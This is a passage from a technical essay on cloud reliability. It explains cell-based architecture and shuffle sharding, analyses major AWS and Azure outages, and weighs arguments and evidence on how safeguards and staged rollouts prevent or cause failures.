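The simplest map hashes the merchant's identifier, divides the hash by the number of cells, and uses the remainder as the cell number. This spreads merchants evenly, but adding an eleventh cell would move about 91 percent of them, because most remainders change. A common alternative is to hash merchants into a large fixed number of buckets, such as 20,000, and keep a table of which cell holds each bucket. An eleventh cell then takes over about 9 percent of the buckets, and the rest stay where they are. AWS also recommends an override table that sends particular customers to particular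 cells, for testing or to quarantine a customer who causes trouble.

### One request and one migration

A shopper opens a page in the shop of merchant 4711. The router hashes the identifier to get bucket 18,204, looks up the bucket in memory, and forwards the request to the bucket's cell, cell 7. Cell 7's load balancer picks a web server, which reads the product from cell 7's database and sends the page back. The request involves no other cell and doesn't involve the control plane, so the page would load even if the control plane were down.

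Later, merchant 4711 becomes so busy that the company gives it a cell of its own, cell 11. The control plane moves the merchant in four steps:

1. It copies the merchant's data to cell 11, while cell 7 still serves the shop and holds the authoritative version.
2. When the copy has caught up with the latest orders, it makes cell 11's version authoritative.
3. It changes the router's map. Cell 7 redirects any requests that still arrive from a router with the old map.
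4. It deletes the merchant's data from cell 7.

The second step needs the most care, because if both cells accept orders even for a moment, the two copies will differ and the shop may sell the same item twice. Pausing new orders for a few seconds avoids this. Redirection also makes the two cells depend on each other temporarily, so the control plane should finish the move quickly. AWS advises teams to build the migration tool at the start, because they will need it as soon as a customer outgrows a cell.

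### How large a cell should be

A cell has to be big enough for the largest customer and small enough to test at full load. If tests show that a cell works reliably up to 10,000 requests a second, the company sets that as the maximum and adds cells as traffic grows. Engineers can push one cell past its breaking point at reasonable cost, whereas simulating all the merchants at once would take ten times the traffic. As a service without cells grows, it regularly reaches sizes at which nobody has run it before. Testing a cell doesn't test the router or the control plane, which still have to grow with the whole service.

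Smaller cells limit the damage further. With 100 cells instead of ten, one failure affects 1 percent of merchants. But engineers have 100 copies to monitor and update, and each has less room for surges. If a merchant with 1 percent of all traffic doubles its traffic, the load on an average cell rises by 10 percent when there are ten cells and doubles when there are 100. A merchant that needs more than 10,000 requests a second doesn't fit in any cell. The company would have to split it by a second key, such as the shopper's country, and some of its requests would involve two cells.

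Cells don't automatically improve average availability. AWS acknowledges that a service with n cells might have n times as many failures, each doing 1/n of the harm. AWS still expects availability to improve, because engineers test each cell at its maximum size and have fewer machines to examine after a failure, but it gives no measurements. Cells help most clearly with faults that would otherwise spread to everyone, such as overload or a bad release.

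AWS also asks teams whether they would rather have all customers see 5 percent of their requests fail, or 5 percent of customers see every request fail. The formula for expected harm gives the same result for both. If failures are random, spreading them across all customers is often better, because a single retry cuts the failure rate from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. Cells make more sense when retries don't help, or when an uncontained fault would grow from 5 percent to 100 percent.

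### Releasing one cell at a time

Cells are natural stages for a staged rollout. The first cell can serve as the canary. Because it has its own database, a release that overloads the database slows that cell but not the control group, so comparing the two reveals the problem. If the new version corrupts data, it damages only that cell's data.

Changing 100 cells one at a time, with an hour between them, would take more than four days. If each wave is twice as large as the last, seven waves cover all 100. The first cell may lack a customer whose data triggers a bug, so a team should include a cell with varied customers in an early wave.

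For the physical servers under its virtual machines, Amazon updates different zones in a region on different days.

### Shuffle sharding

Even with cells, one customer who sends a flood of requests, or a request that crashes servers, can harm everyone in the same cell. Shuffle sharding reduces this harm by giving each customer a different combination of servers.

Take eight servers. If a company splits them into four fixed pairs and assigns each customer to a pair, a bad customer can disable one pair and cut off a quarter of the customers. If it gives each customer any two of the eight servers, the number of possible pairs is

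8 × 7 / 2 = 28

A bad customer still disables two servers, but only about one customer in 28, or 3.6 percent, has exactly the same two. Twelve of the 28 pairs include one of the disabled servers, and the other 15 include neither. (AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* gives 56 combinations instead of 28, because it counts each pair twice.)

Shuffle sharding lowers the failure rate only if clients with one working server notice that the other has failed and retry on the working one. Otherwise, half of their requests fail, and the overall failure rate is 1/28 + (12/28 × 1/2), or 25 percent, the same as with fixed pairs, with the failures spread over more customers. Retries lower the rate to 3.6 percent, but each of the six remaining servers gets about 29 percent more work and needs the capacity for it.

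The numbers improve quickly in a larger fleet. With five servers per customer out of 100, there are 75,287,520 combinations. This is how other customers' servers overlap with those of one bad customer:

| Servers shared with the bad customer | 2 servers out of 8 | 5 servers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 77% |
| One | 43% | 21% |
| Two | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Three | – | 0.06% |
| Four | – | 0.0006% |
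| Five | – | 1 in 75 million |

Among a million customers, probably none would share all five servers with the bad customer, and about six would share four. Those six would each have only one working server, and their clients might need five attempts to find it. Clients therefore need short timeouts, and their requests must be safe to repeat. The service also has to keep each customer's requests on that customer's assigned servers. If a load balancer sends a harmful request to any healthy server, the request can still crash the whole fleet.

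Amazon developed the technique for Route 53, its DNS service, which attackers often flood with traffic aimed at one customer's domain. Specialised filtering equipment for every domain would have cost tens of millions of dollars. According to AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, Amazon instead divided its capacity into 2,048 virtual name servers and gave each domain four of them, which allows about 730 billion combinations. It also guarantees that no two domains share more than two servers, which still allows up to about 357 million domains. During an attack, the traffic goes to the victim's four servers, and every other domain has at least two servers left. Amazon can then move the victim to capacity it reserves for attacks.

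After reading Amazon's account, Grafana Labs adopted shuffle sharding for Cortex, a monitoring database that many customers share. Shuffle sharding is harder for services that store data, because each server assigned to a customer needs a copy of that customer's data. It also does not protect against a bad release that reaches every server. Teams can use it inside a cell, but using it across cells would create the connections that cells are supposed to remove.

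### Companies that moved to cells

When Amazon opened its second cloud region, in Ireland, it considered running both regions as one seamless network, with "one big S3" for storage, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018). It chose isolated regions instead, and its teams have since used cells within regions for more than a decade.

Slack changed its design after a faulty network link cut one Availability Zone off from others on 30 June 2021. Slack's cloud provider took the link out of service after 48 minutes, but automated checks put it back, and it failed again that afternoon. Cooper Bethea, who led Slack's later migration, recalls in Tern Stories' *We Should Be Able to Drain an AZ* that about 1 percent of requests failed. Engineers could see which zone was at fault, but they had never removed a third of the site's capacity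 and didn't want to try it for the first time during an incident.

Slack then spent a year and a half rearranging its most important services so that each program calls only others in its own zone. Load balancers in other regions can now move users away from a zone in steps of 1 percent, and work inside the zone stops because no new requests arrive. Programs that store no data were easy to convert, but the main database was much harder because only one copy of each piece of data accepts changes. Engineers had to automate switching to a copy in another zone for thousands of server groups.

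The team practised draining a zone about once a week. In early attempts, engineers made servers fail their health checks on purpose, but when too many failed, the load balancer treated the results as unreliable and sent traffic to all the servers again. The finished system can drain the critical services within about five minutes. Slack's published account measures how traffic moves between zones but doesn't compare outages before and after the change.

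Slack doesn't assign users to particular zones, so its zones are not cells in the strict sense. Draining a zone is a good response when the zone is broken or has a bad release, but if a customer's requests are crashing servers, draining moves those requests to healthy servers. AWS says it didn't design cells to take over each other's work, partly because that requires copying data between them.

Roblox, a gaming platform, faces the same problem because it does want healthy cells to take over from broken ones. It began moving to cells after a 73-hour outage in October 2021, which started with one component in its only active data centre. The company first built a second data centre as a backup, then began dividing both into cells of about 1,400 machines. Roblox (2023) calls a request that makes a cell unhealthy a "query of death" and says it still needs a way to move good traffic out of a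 failing cell while blocking the harmful requests.

By December 2023, cells handled more than 70 percent of Roblox's back-end traffic at peak but included only about 30,000 of its nearly 145,000 machines. Roblox's *How The Infrastructure Group Drives The Future of Everything We Do* (2024) counted 34 cells, and Roblox (2025) described the transition as still under way in June 2025, more than three and a half years after the outage. The transition took this long partly because Roblox had few spare machines. It built some cells, moved work into them, then wiped the machines this freed and used them to build more cells.

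Roblox reports that it saved 125 million hours of user activity a month in the first half of 2023 compared with a year earlier. This is the most concrete result from any of these companies, but it covers all of Roblox's reliability work, including the second data centre, so it doesn't show how much the cells contributed.

DoorDash, a food delivery company, adopted cells to isolate failures while it was growing quickly, according to an AWS summary of a joint talk. *Staying in the Zone* (Wong and Stepanian, 2024) explains that DoorDash allows no traffic between its cells, except that all of them can call a shared "global cell", which runs services that exist only once or haven't been migrated yet. Wong and Stepanian measured costs but not outages. Traffic to one data-collection service in the global cell caused about 20 percent of the company's largest category of charges for moving data between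 zones. After DoorDash moved the service into the same cell as its callers and reduced traffic between zones, the bill fell so much that its cloud provider asked whether something was wrong.

### What cells still share

The router is the most obvious shared part. If it's available 99.99 percent of the time, all customers can lose service for about 53 minutes a year, however many cells are behind it. Buying the router from another company doesn't remove this risk. GitLab, which hosts source code, favoured Cloudflare's network for routing requests to its planned cells (*Cells ADR 001*). With that design, an outage like Cloudflare's in November 2025 could cut off every cell at once.

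Cells usually share systems that engineers seldom think of as part of the service. Each cell may have its own database but still check passwords with the same identity system, find servers through the same DNS service and receive updates from the same deployment tool. GitLab's *Cells* sensibly requires every service to be inside a cell unless there is a documented reason to share it.

Cells also run the same code, so they share any latent defect. Dividing a service into cells still helps if only one cell meets the conditions that trigger the defect. If the trigger is a date, a daily traffic peak or data that reaches every cell, they can all fail together. Google Cloud's regions were separate in June 2025, but they all received the policy with blank fields within seconds. Running different code in each cell would reduce this risk, but few companies could afford to write and maintain several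 versions of their service.

### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

AWS's region in northern Virginia, us-east-1, failed on the night of 19 October 2025. The fault began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs reach DynamoDB through one regional name, which DNS translates into the IP addresses of its load balancers. This account comes mainly from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, and all times are Pacific.

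A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the load balancers to use. Programs called DNS Enactors copy the plan into Route 53. There are three Enactors, each in a different Availability Zone, so that one can do the work if the others fail. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

- One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
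- In the meantime, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
- The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's regional name with its old one.
- The second Enactor was deleting very old plans as part of its normal clean-up, and it deleted this one.

This removed every address from DynamoDB's record at 11:48 pm. It also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the DNS problem at 12:38 am and restored the record at 2:25. Programs could connect again by 2:40, as old DNS answers expired.

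The three zones shared no power supply, but their Enactors all wrote to the same record from the same regional plan. AWS had chosen a single plan to make capacity easier to manage. Two working programs running at different speeds were enough to cause the failure without any machine breaking, which is close to what Perrow meant by a normal accident. Rechecking the plan's age at the moment of writing would have prevented the failure, and so would a rule against deleting a plan in use.

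The DNS fault lasted less than three hours, but the disruption went on until 2:20 pm, 14 and a half hours after it began. Most of the delay came from the system that starts virtual machines. It keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes with a check that relies on DynamoDB. The leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the system had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. This was a metastable failure, and AWS had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 am engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the servers, and by 5:28 all the leases had been restored.

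New virtual machines could then start, but many had no working network connection because another system had a backlog of network settings to send out, which it cleared at 10:36. Meanwhile, health checks on some load balancers kept failing because AWS had put new machines into service before their network settings arrived. An automatic system responded by removing healthy capacity until engineers turned it off at 9:36.

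The outage affected people well beyond the company's own customers, disrupting Amazon's music and video streaming and the messaging app Signal, which was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. A DynamoDB failure in the same region had also affected other services there in September 2015. A long outage in the region four years before this one also began with DNS errors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

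### How far the regional boundary held

The regional boundary did contain the original fault. DynamoDB kept working in other regions, and customers with copies of their tables there could use them, although changes were slow to replicate to and from Virginia.

Other services let the failure spread beyond Virginia. In every AWS region, customers of the data analysis service Redshift who logged in with AWS's identity system, IAM, couldn't run queries for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups through Virginia. Some customers also couldn't sign in to the management console for other regions. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but it blocked legitimate customers because a system that held account data sent it invalid replies. AWS had designed the site to keep working if that system didn't reply, but not if its replies were invalid.

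IAM is partly regional and partly shared. AWS runs a single IAM control plane in Virginia for all its commercial regions. Each region has its own data plane, which AWS describes as essentially a read-only copy of the control plane's settings. If the control plane in Virginia fails, a region can therefore still check existing permissions, but customers may be unable to create roles or change policies. According to AWS, the systems for managing accounts and groups of accounts also have their control planes in Virginia. The firm boundary for identity is the partition, a larger division that separates AWS's commercial regions from those in China and those for the US government (AWS's *Partitions*).

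InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage revived a debate over whether customers should run in several regions or leave the public cloud. A second region would have protected many of them, but only if their service there didn't depend on anything in Virginia. Leaving the cloud wouldn't remove the problem, because a company's own data centres can also share a DNS or identity system.

### Static stability

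Virtual machines already running in Virginia stayed healthy throughout the outage. This was an example of static stability, because the data plane kept working with the state it already had while the control plane failed. A running machine needs a lease only for changes. AWS's *Static stability* says it should even be able to restart without help from the control plane.

When the credentials on some Redshift machines expired, an automatic process tried to replace those machines. The new machines couldn't start, and the process left the affected databases unavailable while it waited. AWS restored the last of these databases at 4:05 am on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended.

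Customers that already had enough servers running in other zones or regions could continue, but those that planned to start replacements during an emergency had to wait for hours. Spare servers aren't enough if the recovery plan also includes creating an identity role, which AWS's *Appendix A* lists as an IAM control plane operation. Teams need to create the roles, copy the data and start the servers beforehand, and then practise switching over without changing any of them.

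A cell router can be statically stable in the same way. If it keeps the map in memory, merchant 4711's shop stays open while the control plane is down, although the company can't add a merchant or move one to another cell. The router also needs a copy on disk, or it will lose the map when it restarts.

The data plane stops working properly when the first stored lease, credential or security certificate it needs expires. Teams can make these last longer than the longest outage they expect, but a stolen credential then also works for longer. A reasonable compromise is to renew them early. If a credential lasts 24 hours and the system renews it every hour, the service always has at least 23 hours left when the identity system fails.

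## When protective systems cause or widen an outage

In the AWS outage of October 2025, much of the harm came from systems that AWS had built to prevent it, such as the spare DNS Enactors and the automatic health checks. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that precautions can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. Each safeguard is another component that can interact with the rest, so engineers who loosen a system's coupling may add interactive complexity.

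E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, thought that common-mode failures came from added complexity, which engineers had often introduced to prevent them. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) reproduces the passage in which Perrow cites him. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium, fitted as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant.

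### Sagan on redundancy

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways redundancy can backfire.

The first is common-mode failure. A second aircraft engine can keep a plane flying when the other stops, but it is also one more engine that can catch fire. In an example reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures disable all the other engines. If each engine fails with probability q, the chance of losing all n engines is

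1 − (1 − 0.4q)ⁿ + (0.6q)ⁿ

The last term is the chance that every engine fails separately, and the rest is the chance that at least one failure spreads. If q is 1 percent, far higher than for a real engine, the risk is 1 percent with one engine, 0.8 percent with two and 1.2 percent with three, so the plane is less safe with three engines than with one. Even if only 1 percent of failures spread, a second engine cuts the risk to 0.03 percent and a third brings no further benefit. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

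People can also become less careful because they expect others to catch a mistake, which Sagan calls social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects the number of reviewers was part of the problem. That is plausible but hard to test, because the most complicated projects also get the most reviews.

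Finally, people take more risks when they feel protected. Sagan explains the 1986 Challenger disaster this way. Managers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters had wanted to postpone the launch, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a backup seal. The cold weakened both seals. Others attribute the disaster more to pressure to launch or to NASA's rules for acceptable risk. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake when it stopped loading new rules on a test machine because it trusted its validator.

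Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in their way, for example by propping open a locked door. Microsoft's engineers did much the same in October 2025, when they bypassed Azure Front Door's protection system during a clean-up.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in a guard force that keeps hiring until security reaches a target. Infiltrators among the guards, the model's form of common-mode failure, made security fall again before it reached the target. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not make the policy backfire, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The model assumes that the ability to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

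### Hochstein's conjecture

Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer formerly at Netflix, noticed a similar pattern in software. Hochstein's *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* is about systems that have reached "a certain level of reliability". It predicts that most of their major incidents will "involve" either a person's attempt to fix a smaller problem or a part that behaves unexpectedly, although its main job is to make the system more reliable.

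His three examples are from Amazon. In 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers leaked memory. In 2015, healthy DynamoDB servers took themselves out of service by following a procedure presumably meant for fault tolerance. In 2017, an engineer investigating a slow billing process for S3, Amazon's storage service, tried to remove a few servers and entered the command incorrectly. Slides by Hochstein (2018) describe another case, in which a non-critical service failed and programs wrote many more log messages about it. The logging code made their threads compete for a lock, which took down production.

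He has stated the idea with varying confidence. He told Stiefel in *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems* that all large failures at reliable services follow the pattern, but in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* he says only that he had "speculated" about two common contributors. The original version, which used "most", is the one worth testing, because a single exception would refute "all".

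### What would count against it

A counterexample to the conjecture would be a major outage at a reliable service that involved no repair or protective system. According to Microsoft, a power interruption hit an Azure data centre in the West US region on 7 February 2026, and customers had trouble for more than 20 hours. This outage counts against the conjecture unless a recovery system prolonged it.

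Another candidate is an AWS outage in Oregon on 24 July 2026. IncidentHub's *The July 24, 2026 AWS us-west-2 Outage* (2026) reports that faulty network hardware caused it and that the first repair restored connections after 20 minutes. The network then had another 12 minutes of trouble as its routes settled. The disruption lasted about half an hour in total, which may be too short to count as major.

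The conjecture is hard to refute because anyone can dismiss a counterexample by saying that the service had not yet reached "a certain level" of reliability. "Involve" is also a weak condition, because large services contain many protective systems. Suppose 30 percent of a service's subsystems exist for reliability and five subsystems misbehave in a typical major outage. Even if protective subsystems are no more likely to misbehave than others, at least one will be among the five in 83 percent of outages (1 − 0.7⁵).

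A protective system or a repair played some part in all nine of these well-known outages: CrowdStrike's in 2024, Google Cloud's in June 2025, AWS's and Azure Front Door's in October 2025, three at Cloudflare, Azure OpenAI's in September 2026 and Microsoft 365's in November 2026. That count includes CrowdStrike's outage, where the validator merely failed to stop a bad rule. A protective system or a repair clearly started only about three of the nine: the AWS outage, Cloudflare's kill-switch outage, and the Microsoft 365 outage, where the defect came from a fix for an earlier problem. Nine famous cases are a poor sample, so these proportions may not hold for outages in general.

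Selection explains much of the pattern, because companies write up the outages that happen and rarely mention the ones their safeguards prevented. Suppose a service has 1,000 faults a year that would each cause a major outage without safeguards. The safeguards stop 998 of them but cause three major outages of their own. Safeguards then cause three of the five major outages, so the conjecture holds, even though the service has 995 fewer outages than it would without them.

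In the Azure gateway incident of 30 September 2026, one safeguard helped to cut off customers' connections, and another, stored settings, restored them. According to Microsoft, a health check marked restarting gateways as healthy before they had loaded their settings. The staged update therefore moved on to their backups too early, and some customers lost both a gateway and its backup.

A fair test would cover every major incident at one company over several years, using definitions fixed in advance. People who had never heard of the conjecture would classify these incidents, along with minor incidents and incidents in less reliable services. If protective systems turned up just as often in those comparison groups, we would learn little from the conjecture about reliable systems in particular. The conjecture would still be useful advice about where to look during an outage.

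### Azure West US, 23 July 2026

A repair cut off Azure's West US region for nearly five hours on 23 July 2026. The outage fits both halves of the conjecture. Hochstein's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes Microsoft's review and identifies seven contributing factors from it.

Microsoft wanted to repair an optical device, which carries network traffic as light through fibre, because the device put the network's reliability at risk. Before such a repair, software identifies the devices that the work will affect (the "blast radius") and moves traffic away from them. A defect made the software list every optical device that carried traffic out of one data centre.

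A safety check should have stopped the repair. It was meant to confirm that at least one of the data centre's two redundant paths to the outside would stay up, but it examined each device separately. When it checked a device on one path, it presumably found the other path working. It approved every device, and the repair disabled both paths. Microsoft had not designed the check for a request covering a whole data centre.

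At 14:44 UTC the system withdrew routes from all these devices at once. Traffic could no longer enter or leave the region, but programs that communicated only within it kept working. The symptoms misled engineers, because the physical links looked healthy and the loss of access from outside networks looked like a routing problem on the wider network. Engineers stopped all physical work in the region but did not connect the outage with the repair, because the preparation for the repair had not succeeded. Hochstein's best guess is that the unfinished repair didn't appear in the log of recent events.

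An automatic recovery system detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them. Every attempt failed because the system needed the connection that the repair had cut.

According to *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026), engineers spent three hours finding the cause. They began reversing the change at 17:45, finished 41 minutes later at 18:26, and declared all Azure services recovered at 19:41. Barua also followed 19 services run by other companies that reported problems because of the outage, and 16 of them still had open incidents after Azure had recovered. Microsoft plans to improve its validation and change control, according to Petri's *Microsoft*.

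### Azure Active Directory, 28 September 2020

In September 2020, a defect in Microsoft's staged-release system sent a bad update to every stage of the rollout at once. The update was to Azure Active Directory (now Entra ID), which signs people in to Microsoft 365 and many other companies' applications. Microsoft normally released changes to this service over several days through five stages, called rings. The first ring contained no customer data, the next had only Microsoft's own users, and customers came last. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis for this week's big Microsoft 365 login issues* (2020) reprints the company's account of the failure.

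The update was meant for the first ring. It crashed the sign-in servers at startup, the kind of fault that a test ring catches. But the release system could not correctly read the deployment metadata, which specified where to install the update, and installed it everywhere at 21:25 UTC.

Monitoring detected trouble within five minutes. At 22:02 engineers knew the cause and started an automatic rollback, but it failed because the defect had also corrupted the metadata that the rollback needed. At 22:47 they began changing the servers' configuration by hand, bypassing the release system, and finished at 23:59. Most customers could sign in normally by 00:23.

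For most of those three hours, only 17 percent of sign-in attempts in the Americas succeeded, compared with 81 percent in Europe, where it was night. People who had signed in before the outage were less likely to notice it. Separate protection for programs that sign in from Azure's virtual machines worked well, and 99.8 percent of their requests succeeded.

The rings gave no protection that night because they all depended on one release system. The rollback wasn't independent either, because it used the same data. Microsoft has since added a way to restore an earlier copy of the metadata, and it rehearses rollbacks more often.

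### Simple safeguards and practised people

Some safeguards add little complexity. In the 19th century, the sheds at DuPont's powder works had flimsy walls on the side facing the river, so explosions blew out over the water instead of damaging the next shed (*normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*). A weak wall has no settings and doesn't need to detect anything. Dulac and colleagues add that a ship can carry lifeboats without its designers predicting every way it might sink. A software equivalent is a fixed limit on how many network devices one repair may touch. It is much simpler than a program that calculates blast radius, and it would probably have worked better on 23 July.

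Hochstein considers the added complexity worthwhile. He is glad that cars have airbags and services have health checks, and he compares their failures to an immune system attacking the body.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, reply to Perrow that people can run hazardous operations safely for decades. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists their advice, which includes constant training, learning from near misses, imagining how things could fail, and letting the people closest to a danger act on it. Dulac and colleagues object that these researchers studied fairly simple, loosely coupled operations. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a plane, and its crew know nearly all the technical details of their work. A cloud provider, by contrast, changes its software every day, and no one person understands it all.

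The objection is strong, but practice still helps. Some jobs, such as reversing a release or moving users out of a zone, are much the same whatever the fault, and teams can get good at them. Cooke's *Learning from Incidents* (2003) proposes a system for learning from small incidents as a bridge between the two theories. Such learning covers combinations of faults that have already happened, but the next major outage may involve a new one. Hochstein notes that tests that deliberately break things usually break only one at a time.

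For unknown combinations, he recommends resilience engineering, which means building a general capacity to respond before anyone knows what will go wrong. Examples include on-call engineers and machines that a team can add quickly. The engineers are probably more adaptable, since adding machines did little for Azure OpenAI in September 2026 until somebody changed the health check.

### Recovery tools that work during the outage

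Recovery tools, like kill switches, should not depend on the system they act on. Engineers can list what a tool needs when it is used, such as a network, DNS, a login, stored settings and a way for engineers to communicate, and check whether the outage could take away any of these. On 23 July, a small separate management network could have let the automatic rollback reach the optical devices.

Even a small shared dependency can make a tool and its backup much more likely to fail together. Suppose a main rollback tool and its backup each fail 5 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both tools fail together once in 400 attempts. If a fifth of each tool's failures come from a dependency they share, both fail about once in 86 attempts (0.01 + 0.04² = 0.0116), and the shared dependency causes most of these double failures.

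Microsoft's backup sign-in system depended on part of the main system. Microsoft's *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service* describes the backup as running on separate systems and network paths. When sign-ins failed again in March 2021, the backup could issue tokens, the digital passes that prove a user has signed in, but it did not help because programs still checked those tokens through a part of the main system that had failed (Microsoft's *Notification*).

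The backup now handles some ordinary traffic all the time, so engineers can see whether it works before they need it. It keeps tokens and sessions for up to three days. During an outage, it can't create accounts or change who belongs to a group, according to Virtualization Review (2026). These limits seem sensible, because a backup that did everything the main system does would be about as complicated. Any second way to log in is also attractive to attackers, so it needs strong protection that doesn't rely on the usual login.

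Safety checks should examine the combined result of a change. The check in West US should have tested whether any path would remain after the system withdrew all the listed devices. If a release system can't read where an update should go, it should install it nowhere rather than everywhere. Cloudflare's deletion job of February 2026 had the same flaw, since it treated a missing value as "everything". Engineers also need a record of when each change starts, including its preparation, because a change can do harm even if it never finishes.

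New versions of the release system also need a staged rollout. For a few weeks, a new version can manage the test ring while the old version manages the others. This would not catch a defect that stays hidden until unusual metadata arrives, so the servers in each ring could also reject any update that has not spent the required time in the previous ring. They would have to check that time independently of the release system.

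A service is better off without a safeguard that prevents an hour-long outage every ten years but causes one every five. To estimate how many outages a safeguard prevents, the team needs a record of each time it activated and what would probably have happened otherwise, because without that record they will see only the outages it caused.

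## How well these techniques work and what they cost

There seems to be no controlled study comparing outages with and without these techniques. Most of the evidence comes from companies reporting on their own systems, and the rest comes from surveys and collections of public outage reports.

### Companies' own figures

The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, doesn't explain how Waze arrived at this figure, and it recommends a canary tool that Google helped to build.

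The figure of a quarter is plausible, though. Google's engineers attribute roughly 70 percent of the company's outages to changes in a live system. If the share is similar at Waze, preventing a quarter of all incidents would mean catching about 36 percent of the ones caused by changes.

Google's 70 percent is the share of outages caused by changes, not the share that staged rollouts would prevent. It rises when a company prevents more outages of other kinds. Suppose a service has 50 outages a year from changes and 50 from broken hardware, and spare machines then prevent 40 of the hardware outages. The share from changes rises from 50 to 83 percent, although releases are no more dangerous than before.

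Bad deployments once triggered well over 75 percent of CloudKitchens' outages, according to Dauginis and Chen. The company waited an hour between deploying to each of its three regions, but many bad deployments still reached the third region before anyone noticed. In the third quarter of 2025, its canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases, 82 percent more than in the second quarter. The number of canary releases grew by 28 percent, so the canaries blocked about 42 percent more per release (1.82/1.28).

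That could mean better detection, but also worse code or more false alarms. People check a random sample of the verdicts, and a language model classifies the rest. Dauginis and Chen don't report whether outages fell, which matters most.

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence from a company, measuring how well Azure's system of the same name stops bad rollouts. Over eight months in 2018, the system caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' programs, and about one alarm in 13 was false. It stopped 99.2 percent of suspicious rollouts before they reached production, and no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. In one case, a team was sure its update hadn't caused the failures and had Gandalf's decision overridden. Gandalf stopped the rollout again at the next stage, and the team then investigated and found the fault.

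These are good results, but they come from the people who run Gandalf, who had no control group. Those people also don't report how many outages bad rollouts caused before Gandalf, so the zero has no baseline. Azure's pilot regions have customers too, so a bad rollout caught "before production" can still have reached customers.

Li and colleagues give Gandalf's recall (the share of real faults it caught) for the control plane as 99.8 percent, which looks too high. Gandalf reported 39 incidents, of which two were false alarms, and missed two real faults, so it caught 37 of 39 real faults, or 95 percent. Li and colleagues seem to have calculated the two misses as a share of all 1,200 or so deployments, most of which were harmless.

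Decent evidence, such as Netflix's test with slowed dependencies, shows that the mechanisms behind bulkheads, load shedding and cells work, but very little shows how many outages they prevent. The accounts from Roblox, Slack and AWS don't isolate the effect of their designs on outages.

### Collections of outage reports

Collections of public reports cover many companies and don't rely on any company's evaluation of itself. For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues searched for news of outages at 32 popular services for every month from 2009 to 2015, and read the first 30 results each time. They found 597 unplanned outages. Upgrades accounted for 16 percent of the known causes, the largest share, and faulty configuration accounted for 10 percent.

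These percentages understate the role of changes because they are shares of 340 cause labels, and one outage can have several labels. Of the 242 outages with a known cause, 54 involved an upgrade and 34 involved a configuration fault. Seven involved both, so 81 outages, or a third, involved at least one of the two.

The other 355 outages had no known cause, so the share of all 597 that came from a change could be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of the 355 did, to 73 percent, if all of them did. Google's 70 percent falls within this range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

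Gunawi and colleagues found outages in services of every age, and most kinds of cause turned up in nearly every year. Of the 32 services, 25 averaged less than 99.9 percent availability. A backup helps only if something detects the fault, the switch to the backup goes smoothly, and the backup works. The study includes failures at each of these steps, which helps to explain why backups often don't prevent outages.

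The collection's main weakness is that popular services get more headlines, so they appear to fail more. It also doesn't record which services used canaries or cells, so it can't show whether those helped.

Newer collections have similar problems. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a set of 950 incident reports for testing automatic diagnosis, has 429 from Atlassian, which makes workplace software, and only 120 from Azure. The difference probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how often it fails. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) leaves AWS out of its analysis of causes because AWS gave a cause for only 2.1 percent of its events. The leading causes of outages within one region at Azure and Google Cloud included configuration errors, increased load and failing machines.

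### Surveys

Surveys can reach companies that publish nothing, which matters because cloud providers usually say little about their failures and sometimes don't admit to them, according to Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that 57 percent of operators in the institute's 2026 survey put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000. But survey answers depend on what people remember and how they classify it.

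Estimates of how many outages human error causes depend heavily on classification. *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow* (Gupta, 2025) cites an Uptime estimate of 85 percent for data centres, while Gunawi and colleagues put human error at 4 percent of known causes for online services. The settings differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how human error is defined. Gunawi and colleagues labelled an outage only when a report gave concrete information, whereas a human error label that also covers poor procedures would fit almost any outage.

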